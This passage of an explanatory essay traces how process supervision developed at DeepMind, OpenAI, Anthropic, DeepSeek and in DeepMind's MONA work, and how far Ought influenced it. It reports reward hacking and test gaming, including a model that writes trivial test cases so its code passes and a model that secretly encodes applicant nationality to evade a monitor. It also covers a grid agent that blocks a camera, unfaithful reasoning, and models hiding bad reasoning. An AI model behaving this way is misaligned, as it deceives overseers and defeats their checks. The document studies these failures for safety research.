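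Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as training on human solutions, and it needed only one to four tokens of human-written text per problem instead of hundreds. But it left many more errors in the reasoning traces. The trace error rates are rough estimates from 200 problems per model, and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% in the first row would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

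The outcome reward model's judgements of individual steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspected that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. In school mathematics, a developer can therefore get something close to process feedback without paying anyone to read the steps.

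They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics. Wrong steps in a mathematics problem rarely lead to the right answer, whereas an assistant that manipulates its users may get better ratings for doing so. They advised using outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists and process feedback everywhere else, which is close to what Ought had argued.

### How OpenAI scored each step

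OpenAI repeated the comparison with harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used versions of GPT-4 and MATH, a dataset of mathematics problems. OpenAI paid people to read solutions and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

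A process reward model trained on these labels reads a solution and estimates, after each step, the probability *p* that the step is correct. The score for a solution with *n* steps is the product of these probabilities:

score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Suppose one solution has steps rated 0.99, 0.98 and 0.40, and another has three steps rated 0.90. Multiplying the ratings gives 0.39 for the first and 0.73 for the second, so the program picks the second. A single low rating can therefore rule out a solution whose other steps are rated highly. The ratings also show where the suspected mistake is, whereas an outcome reward model has to learn for itself which part of a failed solution went wrong.

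Given many solutions to each of 500 test problems, the process reward model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. It beat an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, which made the main comparison unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which all the new models learned from the same solutions, with their best process reward model replacing the human labellers. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. The researchers thought this also explained why DeepMind had found so little difference in final answers, since a small amount of process feedback performs about as well as a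 large amount of outcome feedback.

An "alignment tax" is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision had a negative alignment tax, because the method they considered safer also worked better. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), says that this could lead more developers to adopt process supervision, an outcome Ought had also hoped for.

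However, the experiment tested a checker, and the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the step labels. Lightman and colleagues had trained that model on solutions with correct final answers, to teach it the format, and then left it unchanged. They called training it with reinforcement learning a natural next step but deliberately didn't take it. They also judged the checker by how often the solutions it chose had the right final answer, so their main figures don't show whether the reasoning was sound. They said nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

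### Anthropic's test of decomposition

Anthropic also said in 2023 that it was interested in having models learn good processes instead of only achieving good outcomes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes its experiment closest to Ought's work, which tested whether splitting a question makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to whatever actually produced the answer.

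One of their questions is whether The Shins formed before Paramore. With an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers. In "factored decomposition", it first writes subquestions, such as when each band formed. It answers these in separate calls that don't include the original question, then uses the answers in a final call to answer the original question. In an intermediate method, the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single call.

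The researchers tested faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they planted a mistake in the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed, as it should if the model relies on that reasoning. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the suggestion in the reasoning they examined, so a large drop in accuracy meant that something outside the stated reasoning had influenced its answers.

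| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Subquestions in one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Separate calls helped most against the wrong suggestion, because the calls that answered the subquestions did not include it. Writing subquestions in a single call did not give this protection. The result supports Reppert and colleagues' argument for composition, made a few months earlier, that limiting a call's input is a way to make its answer depend on the intended reasoning.

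Here the alignment tax was about four points of accuracy. Some failures resembled those in Ought's experiments with people, as when the model wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without more context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested one model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions and hadn't trained it to decompose them. They thought further training might eliminate this tax. But a laboratory that cared mostly about accuracy had little reason in 2023 to choose factored decomposition over a chain of thought.

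### Step labels from final answers

Human step labels are expensive, especially where the labellers have to be experts, so developers looked for ways to produce them automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025), a project on mathematics problems with images, describes a common method called Monte Carlo estimation. The developer takes a partly finished solution, has a model complete it many times, and counts how often it reaches the right answer:

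estimated quality of the steps so far = correct completions ÷ all completions

If six of eight completions succeed after the third step but only one of eight after the fourth, the estimate falls from 0.75 to 0.125, so the fourth step probably contains a mistake.

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a more efficient version of this method to produce more than 1.5 million step labels without human annotation. A checker trained on these labels, combined with a form of voting, raised the success rate of Google's Gemini Pro model on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%.

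The developer gets a score for every step, but each score is a forecast of the final result, and nobody has judged whether the step itself is sound. This rarely matters in mathematics, for the reason Uesato and colleagues gave, but it could matter a lot for a research agent whose grader favors confident reports. If exaggerating the evidence in step four makes a high grade more likely, Monte Carlo estimation will label that step as good, even though a person who compared it with the source would reject it.

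The problem is greatest for agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action is often unclear outside mathematics, so developers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. A process reward model trained on these estimates gives more detailed feedback than a final grade, but it lacks the independence from outcomes that attracted Ought to process supervision.

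### The turn to checkable final answers

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI didn't publish how it rewarded that reasoning, so outsiders can't rule out that scores for individual steps had some role. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek was much more open about its own reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first version, R1-Zero, learned to reason without any human examples of reasoning or any judgement of its steps.

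For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 responses. A simple program checked whether the final answer was right, or ran the code if the task was programming, and gave a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the correct format. Training then compared each response's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, a right answer earns a reward of 1, and the format is always correct. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. As with REINFORCE, a response with the right answer gets full credit even if its reasoning contains a blunder.

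The method worked well on problems with checkable answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also began to check its own work and try other approaches, although nobody had taught it to.

DeepSeek said it did not use neural reward models, whether outcome or process, on reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining the reward models to keep up takes a lot of computing power and complicates the procedure. It had also tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, adds that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

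The point about exploitation applies equally to outcome reward models. DeepSeek preferred a fixed rule to a learned judge, and mathematics has fixed rules for checking final answers but usually not for checking steps. A more specific objection to process supervision is that steps are hard to define and judge. Elicit mostly avoids this problem because people designed its steps for a particular kind of task, so "does this trial have a placebo group?" is a well-defined question whose answer someone can check. A general reasoning model has no such list of steps.

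DeepSeek also disagreed with Ought about whether human reasoning is worth imitating. It suspected that examples written by people limit performance, because a model that copies them can't discover better ways to think.

R1-Zero partly bore out Ought's prediction that parts trained only for the final result would become hard to read. Its reasoning was often difficult to follow and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. This was far from a private code, but DeepSeek thought it needed fixing. For the released model, R1, it began with thousands of examples of more readable reasoning and added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek, though focused on outcomes, kept it because people preferred the more readable result. The reward did nothing to make the reasoning more accurate.

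There is still no good way to use outcome training for the tasks Ought cared about most. DeepSeek said that reliable rewards are hard to construct for work such as writing. It used a learned model of human preferences for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because with longer training R1 might learn to exploit the preference model. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning to produce models that surpass people at tasks a program can check, but described tasks without a reliable reward as an open challenge, a gap like the one Ought had predicted in 2022.

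### Process rewards after DeepSeek-R1

Research on process reward models continued after DeepSeek dropped them, but much of it deals with their weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that in earlier tests these models typically failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than critic models, which are general language models prompted to review a solution step by step. This weakens the case for collecting hundreds of thousands of labels, since a developer can get a better checker by writing a prompt.

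*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on the scores of a process reward model, a step Lightman and colleagues left out, can learn to exploit the reward model's quirks without reasoning any better. A checker that is good at choosing among solutions may be a poor target for training, because training rewards the model for exploiting the checker's mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes avoiding learned judges altogether. Each step declares its input and output types, and ordinary software checks that it keeps to them. This check is hard to fool, but it covers only what can be written as a rule. For example, it could confirm that a step returned a number of participants, but not that the number matched the one in the paper.

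Some newer research has moved closer to what Elicit does. *PRO-Step* (2026) observes that process reward research still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. It instead studies a system that searches for passages and answers questions from them. The reward model judges whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it. It writes an explanation before giving a verdict, which makes its mistakes easier to find. *BioPRM* (2026) does something similar for biology laboratory protocols, judging each step and, separately, the whole protocol. These projects show that step feedback can extend to scientific work, but they aren't evidence that a large laboratory trains its main models this way.

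Laboratories now often avoid grading the chain of thought during training, because a model graded this way may learn to hide bad reasoning instead of giving it up. Two of Ought's aims can therefore conflict, since feedback on the steps in a chain of thought may make it less useful for inspection. The conflict is weaker in a composition like Elicit's, where a developer can check a step's output against a source without having to trust the model's account of its thinking.

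### DeepMind's use of foresight instead of outcomes

The closest descendant of Ought's safety argument at a large laboratory is probably Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed it to prevent an AI system from learning a harmful plan even when nobody could recognize it as harmful. The senior author of their paper, *MONA*, is Rohin Shah, who had defended factored cognition against John Wentworth's critique in 2022.

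Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. An agent can therefore learn to use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. MONA rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of how useful it will be later:

reward for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer has to approve the action without seeing its results. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance. Ought's process-based business adviser uses the same idea.

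In one of the tests, a language model first writes test cases for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. The first step is rewarded if the test cases are correct, even if they are too easy. Suppose that correct test cases and passing code each earn 1 point, and that the model's code would pass thorough test cases half the time and trivial ones every time. The expected total is then 1.5 points for thorough test cases and 2 for trivial ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial ones. Under MONA, the points for the code don't count towards the first step. If the overseer gives thorough test cases an extra half point for being useful and trivial ones nothing extra, the thorough ones earn 1.5 points and the trivial ones 1.

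These numbers are invented, but the actual experiment had a similar result. With ordinary training, the model learned to write test cases that all had the same correct output, which made the code trivial to write. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests.

In another test, a model reviewed loan applications while a monitor watched its notes for any mention of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality secretly and use it in the decision, a small example of the private code that end-to-end training can produce. MONA prevented this by removing the reward the first step would have gained from the second. In the last test, a simple agent in a grid world learned under ordinary training to block a camera so that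 it could score twice for the same kind of task.

The ordinary training in these experiments already rewarded individual steps, but it still led to cheating over several steps because each step also got credit for later rewards. A developer who wants the safety that Ought described therefore needs to score each step and also control where the approval comes from and how far ahead the training optimizes. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA's approval can't come from automatic step labels that depend on results, which rules out Monte Carlo estimation. When they let outcomes influence the approval, the cheating could return.

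Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't stop an agent from fooling the overseer in a single step, for example by telling users what they want to hear. It also prevents the agent from learning excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled experts and later turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer might not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept losing such strategies when systems are far more capable than people. They don't recommend training today's systems with MONA because they consider the dangers of those systems limited.

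The experiments were also small. Two of them had only two steps, and the researchers designed all three to bring out the kind of cheating that MONA prevents. The experiments show that the mechanism works, but not what a commercial agent that takes hundreds of steps would lose by using it.

### What developers did when rewards went wrong

DeepSeek's experience is a small test of Ought's forecast that early trouble with outcome-based systems would push people towards process. DeepSeek saw models exploit their rewards, which is the kind of trouble Ought meant, but it kept training on outcomes and chose a reward that was harder to exploit.

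When developers notice bad behaviour, they usually seem to respond by changing the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues call this "patching" and describe most work on the problem this way. Uesato and colleagues had warned in 2022 that this approach fixes the most noticeable problems and may leave the subtler ones. But patching is cheap, keeps the performance that outcome training provides, and works as long as someone notices the behaviour. A developer under commercial pressure will probably keep patching rather than adopt a new design until the patches visibly stop working.

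DeepSeek's trouble also occurred during training and harmed no users, so it is weak evidence of what a hospital or a government would do after a serious accident. Elicit's drug-industry customers aren't a test of the forecast either, because they needed traceable evidence for regulators before research agents existed.

Ought's hope that process-based methods would be a realistic option by then has held up better. MONA is an attempt to prepare such an option in advance, though its researchers say it isn't needed yet. However, DeepMind developed it in its own research, and a method tested in only three small experiments may not be ready if developers suddenly need it.

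### How much of this came from Ought

Researchers at all three laboratories knew Ought's work. Uesato and colleagues cite the 2022 essay as an earlier use of the distinction between process and outcome, and as a source for the concern that training on outcomes can produce strategies people don't understand. Lightman and colleagues cite it when they argue that process supervision is inherently safer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite three of Ought's works: the factored cognition hypothesis, the software for building compositions and the 2023 decomposition tests. Their method is also the most similar to Ought's, and so is its name.

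These citations show that Ought helped researchers explain why process supervision might matter, but they are weaker evidence that Ought caused the experiments. The two papers on mathematics cite Ought's reasons for using process supervision but take their methods from elsewhere, especially from OpenAI's 2021 work on training models to verify solutions. Later researchers seldom rely on Ought to explain the idea. *VeriGate* and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, for example, credit Uesato et al. and Lightman et al. when they introduce process supervision.

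Influence also ran from DeepMind to Ought. Ought's essay credited Uesato, who then led the DeepMind comparison that cites the essay. In 2020, he and other DeepMind researchers had already published a method that stops an agent from gaining by tampering with its feedback. The 2022 comparison describes that method as a particularly pure version of process-based feedback. DeepMind therefore had its own reasons to study the subject.

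In its August 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought named Uesato, Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI among the people outside Elicit who were interested in factored cognition. Bowman later co-wrote Anthropic's paper on its decomposition experiments. Ought's ideas may have spread through people it knew, or researchers with similar interests may have found each other. The published record doesn't show which happened, and both may be true.

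Much of the similarity probably comes from Christiano. Both Uesato and colleagues and Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite the 2018 paper on amplification that he wrote with two co-authors. In 2021 he co-wrote an OpenAI paper on a system that summarized whole books by summarizing short sections and then combining the summaries, with people supervising each summary separately. Uesato and colleagues describe this as a process-based approach, used because feedback on summaries of whole books would have been too costly. OpenAI had therefore built a process-based system, with Christiano's help, before Ought published its essay.

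OpenAI and DeepMind would probably have tried giving models feedback on individual steps in mathematics without Ought, though perhaps somewhat later or with less attention to safety in their explanations. Two organizations can learn an idea from the same person without either learning it from the other. Ought's influence on Anthropic's experiments looks stronger, because Anthropic's researchers drew on factored cognition and on Ought's own tests.

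The citations offer little evidence that Ought influenced developers through a product, as it had planned. Researchers at the three laboratories cite Ought's essays, software and experiments, which a research group could have produced without a commercial product. The 2023 tests began from Elicit's existing methods, but none of the three papers presents Elicit's success with users as a reason to try process supervision, and the first appeared when Elicit was still small. In 2023, OpenAI used its own results in mathematics to argue that the safer method was also the better one.
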